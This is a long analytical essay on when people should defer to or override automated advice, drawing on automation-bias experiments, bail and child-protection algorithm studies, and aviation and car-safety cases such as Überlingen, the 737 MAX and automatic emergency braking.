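According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more when an output is hard to verify, and junior clinicians agree with wrong advice more often than specialists do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people's early experience with a system strongly affects how much they rely on it later, and that automation bias varies with the interface and with how accountable people feel.

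The Dietvorst and Dratsch experiments suggest that people's willingness to follow machine advice depends especially on whether they can see its errors. Dietvorst's participants saw the algorithm's mistakes next to the true results and became less willing to use it, whereas Dratsch's radiologists saw ten good suggestions and then received no clear sign that the later ones were bad.

This combination is a problem for hazard warnings. Most of the invented car's warnings were false, and a driver who ignores a false warning will often find out within seconds that it was false, while the car's all-clears were nearly always right. Drivers would therefore tend to dismiss the warnings and become complacent about the all-clears, though none of these experiments tested that prediction directly. When the stakes are high, drivers should instead heed even doubtful warnings and stay ready to stop when the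 car reports nothing.

Advice may also discourage people from admitting uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. A parent who would otherwise have phoned a doctor might accept a chatbot's answer.

### When a better machine makes people less careful

People may also stop checking because the machine is usually right. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants from their applications, and compared their judgements with objective test scores. He randomly gave the recruiters a perfect AI, a good one, a poorer one or none, and told them which kind they had. Recruiters with better AI assessed the applicants less accurately than those with poorer AI. They spent less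 time on each application and were more likely to select the applicants the AI recommended. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

His explanation holds even if recruiters act sensibly. Suppose that checking a case always reveals the right answer, but a recruiter thinks it is worth the effort only when the AI has more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time, the recruiter checks every case and makes no mistakes. If the AI improves and is wrong only 5 percent of the time, the recruiter stops checking and 5 percent of the decisions are wrong. Errors would then return to zero only if the AI became perfect.

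Real checking is fallible, which weakens the effect. Higher stakes should weaken it too, because they make even a small chance of error worth checking for. But the person checking is often not the one harmed by a mistake.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long had a similar concern. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Supervisors also come to assume that a reliable system needs no watching. This complacency affects experts as well as novices, and training does little to prevent it. The most dangerous systems may therefore be those that work well enough for their supervisors to stop paying attention but still fail too often to run alone.

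Suppose that unaided people make 10 serious errors in 1,000 cases and a machine makes 12. If an alert supervisor catches half of the machine's errors, 6 remain, and the supervised machine is safer than unaided people. If the supervisor grows complacent and catches only a tenth, about 11 remain, and it is more dangerous. A short trial would measure the supervisor's performance before complacency set in. A machine that made only 2 errors in 1,000 cases would be safer than unaided people even if the supervisor caught none of them.

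Some researchers conclude that organisations should generally not use an automated tool for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than a competent human. Where no such tool exists, they recommend automating only the parts of the task that a machine does extremely well, so that people keep real work to do. They accept some use of tools that are obviously imperfect, because people stay alert when they expect mistakes.

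This reasoning supports evaluating a supervised machine on the assumption that its supervisor will eventually catch almost none of its errors. On that assumption, the machine needs to do less harm than people, but not necessarily much less. Requiring a larger margin makes sense mainly as a precaution, because early error rates are uncertain and people who stop practising may be unable to take over when the machine fails. But waiting for a machine to become far better than people means accepting human errors that a slightly better one would have prevented.

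### What short, low-stakes tasks leave out

Participants in these experiments usually risk a small bonus, while a parent deciding whether to cross floodwater risks a child's life. Fear might make that parent more careful, or more determined to get through. Researchers can't let an experiment end in a drowning, so they have to guess how well people's behaviour with hotel reviews carries over to such decisions.

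Thirty cases per participant are too few to study reliable machines. If a machine errs once in 1,000 cases, about 97 percent of participants will finish without seeing an error. Researchers therefore make errors artificially common, as Dratsch and colleagues did by making the advice wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Someone who has used a system for three years without incident may respond to its first failure quite differently from someone who has used an unreliable one for an hour.

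Most tasks also give the person and the machine roughly the same facts. Like the studies based on case files, they therefore leave out the information that only the person has, which makes some overrides worthwhile.

Finally, many experiments count every error equally. In the earlier worked example, letting a person add stops to the machine's own greatly reduced the harm at high stakes. But nearly all the added stops were needless, so an experiment that measured accuracy would show a large drop in accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, where keeping a less accurate human involved may be worthwhile if that person prevents rare but very serious mistakes.

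## Records of overrides in courts and child protection

Courts and child-protection agencies have records of experienced people overriding an algorithm in real cases, sometimes because of facts the software lacks. Most experiments don't include such cases. These overrides are hard to evaluate. If a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm recommended releasing, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court.

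### The outcomes nobody sees

A decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) calls this the selective labels problem. In bail cases, the court will usually learn if a judge was wrong to override a warning and release a defendant. It can't learn whether a judge was wrong to override an all-clear and detain one, because someone in jail can't miss a hearing or rob a shop.

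Suppose a judge detains 100 defendants whom the tool rated safe to release. If 30 of them would have offended, she has prevented their offences but detained 70 people needlessly. If only five would have offended, she has detained 95 needlessly. In both cases, the court records 100 detentions and no offences.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. One of 62 judges then decided. The researchers had to account for not knowing how detained defendants would have behaved if released. If they had assumed the best and then the worst about them all, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 percent.

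Angelova and colleagues narrowed that range using the court's rota. The court sits day and night, and a defendant gets whichever judge is on duty, so judges working similar shifts receive a similar mix of defendants. But the judges' release rates ran from just over 70 percent to more than 95 percent. The most lenient judges' records therefore show how nearly all defendants behave when released. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate and extended the trend to a release rate of 100 percent. They estimated that 14.7 percent of all defendants would have committed misconduct if the court had released everyone.

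Repeating the calculation for only the defendants who scored below a given cutoff shows what would have happened if the algorithm had released only that group. Researchers can then compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so a judge who released 80 percent of defendants is compared with the algorithm releasing the 80 percent it rated safest. This separates skill from leniency, because a judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does but tolerates more risk will override it often yet do no worse on this test.

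### Sixty-two bail judges

The judges overrode 54 percent of the recommendations to detain and 12 percent of the recommendations to release. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69 percent of judges would have had less misconduct if they had released the same number of defendants, chosen at random.

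The comparison with random choice is the more surprising result but also the less certain. It depends on the misconduct rate being slightly higher among the defendants judges released (15.9 percent) than the rate estimated for all defendants (14.7 percent). If both figures are right, only about 9 percent of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, so the judges were jailing the safer people. But the 14.7 percent has a margin of error of about two percentage points, and the 69 percent could be anywhere from about 41 to 97 percent.

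The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm under an alternative method that extrapolates less. The result was also much the same when Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so it can't easily be explained by judges caring more about serious crimes than about missed hearings.

The published figures imply that about 29 percent of the defendants released against the algorithm's advice committed misconduct, twice the rate among those released in line with it. A judge who tracked these overrides would have had trouble noticing the difference, because about seven in ten ended without misconduct.

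These judges also had little chance to gather information of their own. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video, usually lasted less than five minutes and rarely included questions to the defendant. The study is therefore weaker evidence about judges who question defendants.

### What the better judges did differently

The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. Angelova and colleagues could not reliably identify these judges, so they compared the judges who had very probably done worse than the algorithm with all the rest. The rest are a broader group than the 10 percent who did better, and the differences found describe that broader group.

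The better judges did not override less often than the others, and they did not differ clearly in experience, sex, race, politics or legal training. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. But this was the only significant difference among the eight characteristics tested, and eight tests have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one such difference by luck.

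Angelova and colleagues ran a more informative test, similar to Goldberg's comparison of clinicians with formulas that copied them. They built a model that predicted judges' release decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, so whatever they added to those facts made them less accurate. The better judges did better than the model, which suggests that they had useful private information and used it well.

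Both groups had private information, because the report described the charges, the defendant's housing and any concerns noted by court staff. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to aggravating factors noted by staff, such as a threat to a victim. In a survey, the weaker judges rated demographic factors such as race as more important than the better judges did. The better judges put more emphasis on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

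The weaker judges also overreacted to other people's cases. After hearing about a defendant arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, they became more likely to detain unrelated low-risk defendants. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows their release rate falling by about 12 percentage points within two work periods, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

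### A trial in which the algorithm did worse

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict these results. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases in which a judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. In only some of the cases, the judge received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool based on age and criminal history. Receiving the recommendation did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong.

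The tool never decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the range of results it could have had if it did. When the judge released someone for whom the tool recommended cash bail, the defendant's later behaviour shows whether the tool was wrong. But when the judge required cash bail and the tool recommended release, no one knows what the defendant would have done without cash bail, so the researchers had to allow for every possibility. Even with that allowance, the tool would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did.

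| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 62 | 1 |
| Cases | 37,855 | 1,891 |
| Strict decision | Detention, including for unpaid bail | Requiring cash bail, even if the defendant pays it |
| How often the tool recommended it | About 16% | About 36% |
| How often judges chose it | About 17% | About 25% |
| Main measure | Misconduct among released defendants at equal release rates | All errors, counted equally, at the tool's own threshold |
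| Result | 90% of judges did worse than the tool | The tool did worse than the judge |

The tool's threshold may explain much of the difference. About 5 percent of the Dane County defendants committed a new violent crime. If that was the true rate, a judge who required cash bail in 25 percent of cases would do so needlessly in at least 20 percent of all cases, even if they identified every violent offender. A tool that required it in 36 percent of cases would do so needlessly in at least 31 percent. The tool could therefore have required unnecessary bail more often without being any worse at ranking defendants by danger. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by comparing the judges and the algorithm at equal release rates.

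Whether the judge or the tool did better also depends on how bad each kind of error is. For violent crime, the Dane County judge was clearly preferable to the tool only if a missed crime is less than about three times as bad as an unnecessary demand for cash bail. Most people would probably put the ratio higher, in which case neither was clearly preferable. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly preferable if a missed date is no more than about 0.6 times as bad as an unnecessary demand for cash bail. That seems reasonable, because someone who can't pay may lose a job while in jail.

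Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and its decisions were again harsher than the judge's. They describe all these results as an illustration of their method because the data are interim. With only one judge in the trial, nobody can tell whether the Dane County judge was typical or would have been among the best in the other city.

Override rates are an imperfect record of what judges believe about danger. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions overall. But Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. She argues that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, which fits the earlier point about blame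 for overriding an algorithm. If so, judges sometimes follow a recommendation when overriding it would have helped.

### The Allegheny screening tool

Child-protection staff face a similar choice when someone reports a family to a hotline. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a predictive tool to help with these decisions since 2016. Allegheny County (2024) lists similar tools in Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties. Allegheny's tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency will later remove the child from home. Staff in effect override a warning when they ignore a high score, and an all-clear when they investigate despite a low one.

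A software fault in Allegheny County provided an unusual test of whether staff could recognise the tool's mistakes. Because of the fault, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs and showed staff wrong scores for some children. De-Arteaga and colleagues could work out what the scores should have been, so they could identify errors without knowing what would have happened to each child. Staff did not catch every error, but they followed the tool less often when its score was wrong, even when ignoring it required a supervisor's approval.

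Wrong inputs are probably among the easiest errors for a person to catch, because a worker who has read the family's file may notice that the score doesn't fit it. The study provides less evidence on whether staff can recognise cases in which the tool had the right facts but still misjudged the danger.

Staff discretion also reduced racial disparities. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the county's actual decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The disparity between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation would have been 20 percent under the tool alone, but was 9 percent in the workers' decisions. In interviews, workers said they considered a family's whole situation and adjusted for the tool's limitations.

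This is good evidence that the workers made decisions more equal, but not that they judged danger better. The disparity would narrow just as much if workers overlooked Black children who were in danger as if they spared Black families needless investigations. Researchers need to know what happened to the children to tell which occurred.

### Trials that measured harm to children

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) used hospital records to evaluate a trial covering 4,681 children reported to the authorities in a Colorado county. Teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They could see a score like Allegheny's for a random group of households, but not for the others. The score summarised the family's history but left out the allegation in the current call, so the workers always had an important piece of information that the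 tool lacked.

Among children reported in the first year, access to the score reduced later hospital visits for injuries from 0.21 to 0.15 per child, or 29 percent. The margin of error runs from about 6 to 51 percent. Some caution is warranted because Grimon and Mills had not planned to analyse only the first year's children, but they report that the main results hold when they include everyone.

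Workers achieved this without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring children more often. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. Investigators found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6 percent otherwise. Notes from the meetings show that teams with the score paid more attention to the new allegation, to every child in the report and to who had custody. Grimon and Mills suggest that teams with the score spent less effort piecing together the family's history. That is plausible. However, their main test of whether teams chose better used later harm to children whom nobody investigated, and the result was only borderline significant.

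The Colorado trial also complicates the findings on race from Allegheny County, where people reduced a disparity in the tool's recommendations. In Colorado, workers without the score investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, and the difference disappeared when workers had the score. This result is uncertain, however, because the trial included only about 170 Black children.

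*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second randomised study, of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who received a score acted on it, and the children at highest predicted risk received more foster placements and services. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened. Reports are a less direct measure of harm than hospital visits because they also depend on someone noticing a problem and deciding to call.

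Both trials support giving staff a score, but neither had a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimated the best results the algorithm could have achieved without people. Workers with the score compared favourably with those estimates, but the estimates were too imprecise to show which was better. Grimon and Mills also found that workers could pick out children with high scores who later came to little harm. It was therefore unlikely to help to remove workers' right to override a warning by requiring an investigation above a certain score.

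### How an institution could tell whose overrides help

The people whose overrides help seem to have relevant facts that the tool lacks and to weigh them sensibly. A court could identify them by their past results, but not by seniority or by how often they disagree with the algorithm. Skill at overriding seems to last. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges whose misconduct rates were predicted from the earlier half to be one point higher than the algorithm's had rates about 0.7 points higher, on average, in the later half.

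One person's record is usually too short to compare reliably with an algorithm's. If about 15 percent of released defendants commit misconduct, a court needs roughly 1,750 released defendants per judge to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 2.4 percentage points between the judge's rate and the algorithm's with a standard statistical test, even if it knows the algorithm's rate exactly. The average judge in the study released only about 500 defendants in nearly three and a half years.

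Institutions could learn faster by scoring the reasons for overrides as well as the people who make them. Staff would record their reason for each override before anyone knew the outcome, and the institution would pool overrides made for the same reason. It might find that overrides based on untreated mental illness improve on the tool's judgement, while those based on an out-of-state address don't. The institution could then add useful reasons to the tool as inputs, as Meehl recommended for recurring exceptions.

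Recording reasons doesn't reveal unseen outcomes, so the institution would also need some randomness in who decides or who sees the score. Assigning cases by rota takes little effort. A court may have good reason to send its hardest cases to its most trusted judge, but doing so will make that judge's record look worse and make it much harder to check whether the trust is justified.

With this evidence, an institution could give different people different powers to override. It might let a judge with a strong record act alone but require one with a weak record to get a colleague's agreement. Angelova and colleagues similarly argue that no single override policy will suit everyone. The parent at the flooded road will never face enough floods to build such a record, but a manufacturer could pool the reasons thousands of drivers gave for ignoring a warning, provided it also found out how deep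 the water was for those who turned back.

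## Accident investigations and field data on drivers and pilots

Flight recorders can provide some of the information missing from court records. After a crash, investigators can usually establish what the machine advised and what the crew did, and sometimes what would have happened if the crew had done the opposite.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo jet bound for Brussels were converging at right angles over southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. Each carried a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates when they will be closest. At that height, TCAS gives a traffic warning about 48 seconds before the closest point. At about 35 seconds, it gives a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The computers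 on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend".

The timeline below comes from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official account by Germany's air accident investigators.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller in Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic warning | Traffic warning | |
| 43 | | | Instructs the Tupolev to descend quickly |
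| 36 | Starts descending as TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent, and the captain complies | |
| 29 | Continues descending | | Repeats the instruction |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent | |
| 13 | | Crew report their TCAS descent | Does not hear the report |
| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb | | |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard them died.

A copilot who had no duties on the Tupolev's flight pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot mentioned the advisory again eight seconds before the collision, but nobody acted on it.

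The controller was in a poor position to guide the aircraft. He was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, and maintenance had shut down his main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone him. He told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right when it was to their left. He then turned to a third aircraft, believing he had solved the problem.

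Yet according to BFU, the controller's instruction to the Tupolev to descend would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, concludes that the collision would not have happened if both crews had followed TCAS. Instead, the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS.

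A TCAS advisory is more like a red light than a flood warning, because it is much more useful if the other crew obeys theirs. Even a captain who judged the traffic perfectly could have caused a collision by ignoring what TCAS had just advised the other crew to do. Preemption is therefore easier to defend for a crew following TCAS than for a driver alone on a wet road.

The Tupolev's crew had reasons to follow the controller rather than TCAS. Their manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid, although another paragraph prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS advisory. International guidance also allowed pilots to use their "best judgement". The crew had taken a TCAS course but had never practised responding to its advisories in a simulator.

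There had also been a warning 17 months earlier, when two Japan Air Lines aircraft nearly collided. A controller confused their flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending after TCAS advised a climb, while the other aircraft followed its own TCAS's advice to descend. The 747 dived underneath it, seriously injuring nine people aboard the 747.

TCAS could reverse its advice if a crew flew the wrong way, but the version in use at Überlingen could do so only after the aircraft had swapped places in height and moved more than 100 feet apart. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended almost together, so TCAS did not reverse its advice. Engineers relaxed this requirement in a version published in 2008.

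Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that pilots follow an advisory even if a controller contradicts it. The International Civil Aviation Organization adopted stronger rules in March 2003, which took effect that November. BFU later proposed wording under which pilots must respond at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports Eurocontrol's view that advisories take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. A captain may therefore depart from an advisory to avoid a danger the system does not cover, such as a mountain, but not because he or she judges the traffic differently.

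### A fighter jet that avoids the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), used on American F-16 fighters, takes the controls itself, whereas TCAS leaves the flying to the crew. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain, and if the pilot has not acted by the last safe moment, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

Pilots fly undamaged fighters into the ground because they become disoriented, concentrate too hard on something else or lose consciousness in a tight turn. DefenceTalk reports 34 such F-16 crashes in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to this kind of crash.

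The Air Force began installing the automatic ground collision avoidance system in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months, and that two other F-16 pilots died in ground crashes in the last two months of 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 saves. The figures may differ only because the organisations counted at different times.

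Edwards AFB reports that one of the rescued pilots was a trainee who had passed out. His case is unusually clear evidence for letting a machine act alone, because he was unconscious and could not judge the danger himself. A system that only gave warnings or waited for permission would not have saved him.

Auto GCAS has a pilot override, according to Defence Blog. An override is probably less risky here than in most systems, because Auto GCAS acts so late that an alert pilot will normally have pulled up already. The pilot and the system should therefore seldom conflict unless something is wrong with one of them. The remaining risk is that a disoriented pilot who is sure the system is wrong will override it when it is right.

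The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. A list of saves can't confirm that figure because it leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent. It also leaves out needless pull-ups, which could be dangerous in close formation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Software that took control from pilots to avoid a stall contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle. The MAX's large engines, mounted further forward than on earlier models, tended to push the nose up when this angle was already steep. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

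When Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, its left angle-of-attack sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS responded as if the aircraft were close to stalling and pushed the nose down. The captain could interrupt it with a switch on his control column, but MCAS started again five seconds after he let go. He countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the sea, and all 189 people aboard died.

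The crew could see that something was wrong because the captain's control column had been shaking since take-off to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' displays of speed and altitude disagreed. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The alert for disagreement between the two angle sensors did not work on this aircraft because Boeing had mistakenly linked it to an optional display. Pulling back on the column, which would have stopped automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS.

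The crew could have cut power to the motor moving the tail by turning off two switches. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the simulator tests behind this assumption had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 knew more when the same thing happened on 10 March 2019, because Boeing and the American regulator had drawn attention to the switches after the first crash. They turned off the power, as the written override procedure directed, but could not complete the procedure because the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail with the hand wheel. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

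Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and stays inactive if they differ too much. Suppose each sensor gives a false steep reading on one flight in 100,000, independently of the other. Software that relies on one sensor will act wrongly on one flight in 100,000. Software that requires both to agree will act wrongly on about one flight in 10 billion, but will be unavailable on about two flights in 100,000. That is a good trade for MCAS, because an airliner can do without it in ordinary flight. The revised version also acts only once for each steep reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column.

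### Signs that can be checked at the time

The Tupolev's crew should have deferred to their machine, but the 737 crews needed to disable theirs. These cases suggest several checks a person could make before deciding whether to defer, although the checks are based on hindsight and would need testing on other cases.

Agreement between instruments is reassuring only if they rely on independent sensors. On the Lion Air flight, the shaking column seemed to confirm what MCAS was doing, but both were responding to the same faulty sensor. If two readings disagree, at least one is wrong, but a pilot can't tell which from the readings alone. Airliners carry standby instruments for speed and altitude partly for this reason. In the invented flood case, a depth marker beside the road would give the parent a reading independent of the car's, but a phone app using the car's data would not.

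The time available also matters. When TCAS gave its advisories over Überlingen, the aircraft were about 13 kilometres apart and closing at more than 360 metres per second. TCAS assumes that pilots respond within five seconds. The BFU concluded that neither crew could have avoided the collision by sight in the dark, and that checking an advisory with a controller could use up the time needed to follow it. People can settle such cases only in advance, by adopting a rule and practising it. The Lion Air flight lasted about 11 minutes, which in principle was long enough to diagnose the fault. But alarms and the struggle with the controls took up much of the crew's attention. A parent who has already stopped at the water's edge has time to look for other evidence.

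A machine is much easier to use safely if it detects and reports its own failures. During the maintenance in Zurich, the controller's screen had lost a visual alert that would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision. Nothing on the screen indicated the loss, so the lack of a warning looked the same as an all-clear. BFU recommended that workstations show when the alert is unavailable. MCAS had the opposite fault, because it acted forcefully on a false reading that a comparison with the second sensor would have exposed.

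Finally, a person should consider the harm from each possible error. Disabling a working MCAS in normal flight did little harm, but leaving a faulty one on could be fatal. Ignoring a correct TCAS advisory could kill everyone on two aircraft, while following a false one usually leads to an unnecessary climb or descent of a few hundred feet. The same amount of doubt about the machine can therefore justify switching off MCAS but not disobeying TCAS.

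### Automatic emergency braking

There is far more data on emergency braking in cars than on any of these aircraft systems. PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US government, published *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* in 2025. The study combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers with police crash reports from 16 states.

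Nobody recorded how far each car had travelled, so the researchers estimated exposure by counting a kind of crash that the feature should not affect. Suppose cars without automatic braking run into the vehicle ahead 200 times for every 100 of these control crashes, and cars with it do so 102 times. The feature is then associated with a 49 percent reduction. The researchers also adjusted for driver age, weather, speed limit and other factors, and corrected further for recent models because newer cars crash less anyway.

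| Feature | Crash type | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Running into the vehicle ahead | 49.1% fewer | 55.3% fewer | 41.8% fewer |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 8.5% fewer (injury crashes only) | 7.9% fewer | 10.0% fewer |

The reduction in rear-end crashes is estimated at between 48.5 and 49.7 percent. It grew from 45.5 percent for model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6 percent for 2021 to 2023. The reduction in pedestrian crashes is much smaller and much less certain, at between 3.6 and 13.2 percent. It may be smaller because pedestrians are smaller than cars, move less predictably and can step out from behind things. Drivers therefore have much less reason to trust a car to stop for a pedestrian than for the vehicle ahead.

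Even the rear-end figure doesn't show how well the machine judges danger alone. Every car with automatic braking also had a forward collision warning, so drivers probably prevented some of the crashes by braking when they heard it. PARTS also knew only whether a car had left the factory with automatic braking, not whether the driver had turned it off. If many had, the benefit of having it on would be greater than these figures.

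Needless braking is harder to count because it rarely produces a police report. CarExpert's *Yes, this safety tech has really reduced car crashes* mentions reports of "phantom" braking in some models but gives no figures. In February 2022, after 354 complaints in nine months, the US road-safety agency began investigating Tesla cars that braked unexpectedly while using driver assistance, and estimated that about 416,000 cars could be affected. These numbers don't give a rate, since most drivers who experience needless braking never complain and nobody knows how many miles the cars covered with the feature on.

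Drivers can usually cancel automatic braking that they think is a mistake. A United Nations regulation that European countries and Japan apply requires cars to let the driver interrupt emergency braking by a clear action, such as pressing the accelerator hard or using the indicator. Turning the system off must take at least two deliberate steps, and it must come back on when the driver next starts the car. These rules let drivers easily reject a single intervention but make it harder to turn the system off permanently after a false stop.

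A driver who cancels a car's intervention is overriding a warning, with perhaps a second to decide. Pressing the accelerator may be right if the driver can see that the car has braked for a shadow, but a driver who hasn't yet worked out why the car is braking has no such reason to override it. A needless stop will usually do less harm than the collision the car may have detected.

### Supervised automation

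Watching a car drive itself is a much less natural job than driving, and the evidence that supervised automation prevents crashes is weak.

PARTS compared features that help a car stay in its lane. Cars with lane-departure warning and lane-keeping assistance, which intervenes when a car drifts, left the road 5.3 percent less often than cars without them. The reduction was 4.4 percent for cars that also had lane centring, which steers continuously. The margins of error overlap heavily, so the continuous steering made no clear difference. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reductions were 9.2 percent without lane centring and 10.6 percent with it. The comparison doesn't show whether supervised automation is safer, because the researchers didn't know which cars were steering themselves when they crashed, and lane centring is only one part of supervised automation. The study also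 included no Teslas.

In 2024, the American insurance institute and its sister organisation published studies of Nissan and BMW cars that also found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. The institute described partial automation as a convenience feature. The findings don't show that it makes driving more dangerous overall, since it could prevent some crashes and cause about as many others by making drivers less attentive.

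Attention seems to fall as people get used to the system. In an earlier trial by the institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, volunteers drove cars with different amounts of automation for four weeks. By the end, those using a Volvo with lane centring were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as looking at a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The trial had only 20 drivers, but the result fits the complacency researchers have found in other people who supervise reliable machines.

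When the US road-safety agency closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it described 59 crashes in which the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver for at least five seconds. In 19 of them, it was visible for at least ten. A person supervising the car had time to prevent these crashes, so slow reflexes alone do not explain them.

How long a person needs to take over depends on what they are doing and how urgent the request is. Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 miles an hour, with no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and longer on average if they had been reading. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers respond faster in emergencies, and experiments that simulate them often report average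 times of two or three seconds. But those are usually the times until a driver first brakes, steers or grips the wheel. Understanding the traffic well enough to choose the right action may take longer.

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. When it finally identified a collision risk, it held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to reduce false alarms. The operator supervising the car had been looking at her phone. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking so that the two systems would not conflict.

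When Uber's engineers suppressed likely false alarms, they relied on the operator to notice any that were real. This could have worked if the operator had been watching the road. Before lowering a system's sensitivity because a human is present, designers should measure how often that person is paying attention after several uneventful weeks.

### What accident files leave out

Suppose pilots disobey 1,000 TCAS collision advisories and one of those decisions ends in a crash. Investigators will spend years on the crash, while most of the other 999 cases may leave little trace. If disobeying kept 300 of those crews out of real danger, that would not appear in accident reports. The case for obeying TCAS therefore rests on how its paired advisories work, not on how many crashes followed disobedience.

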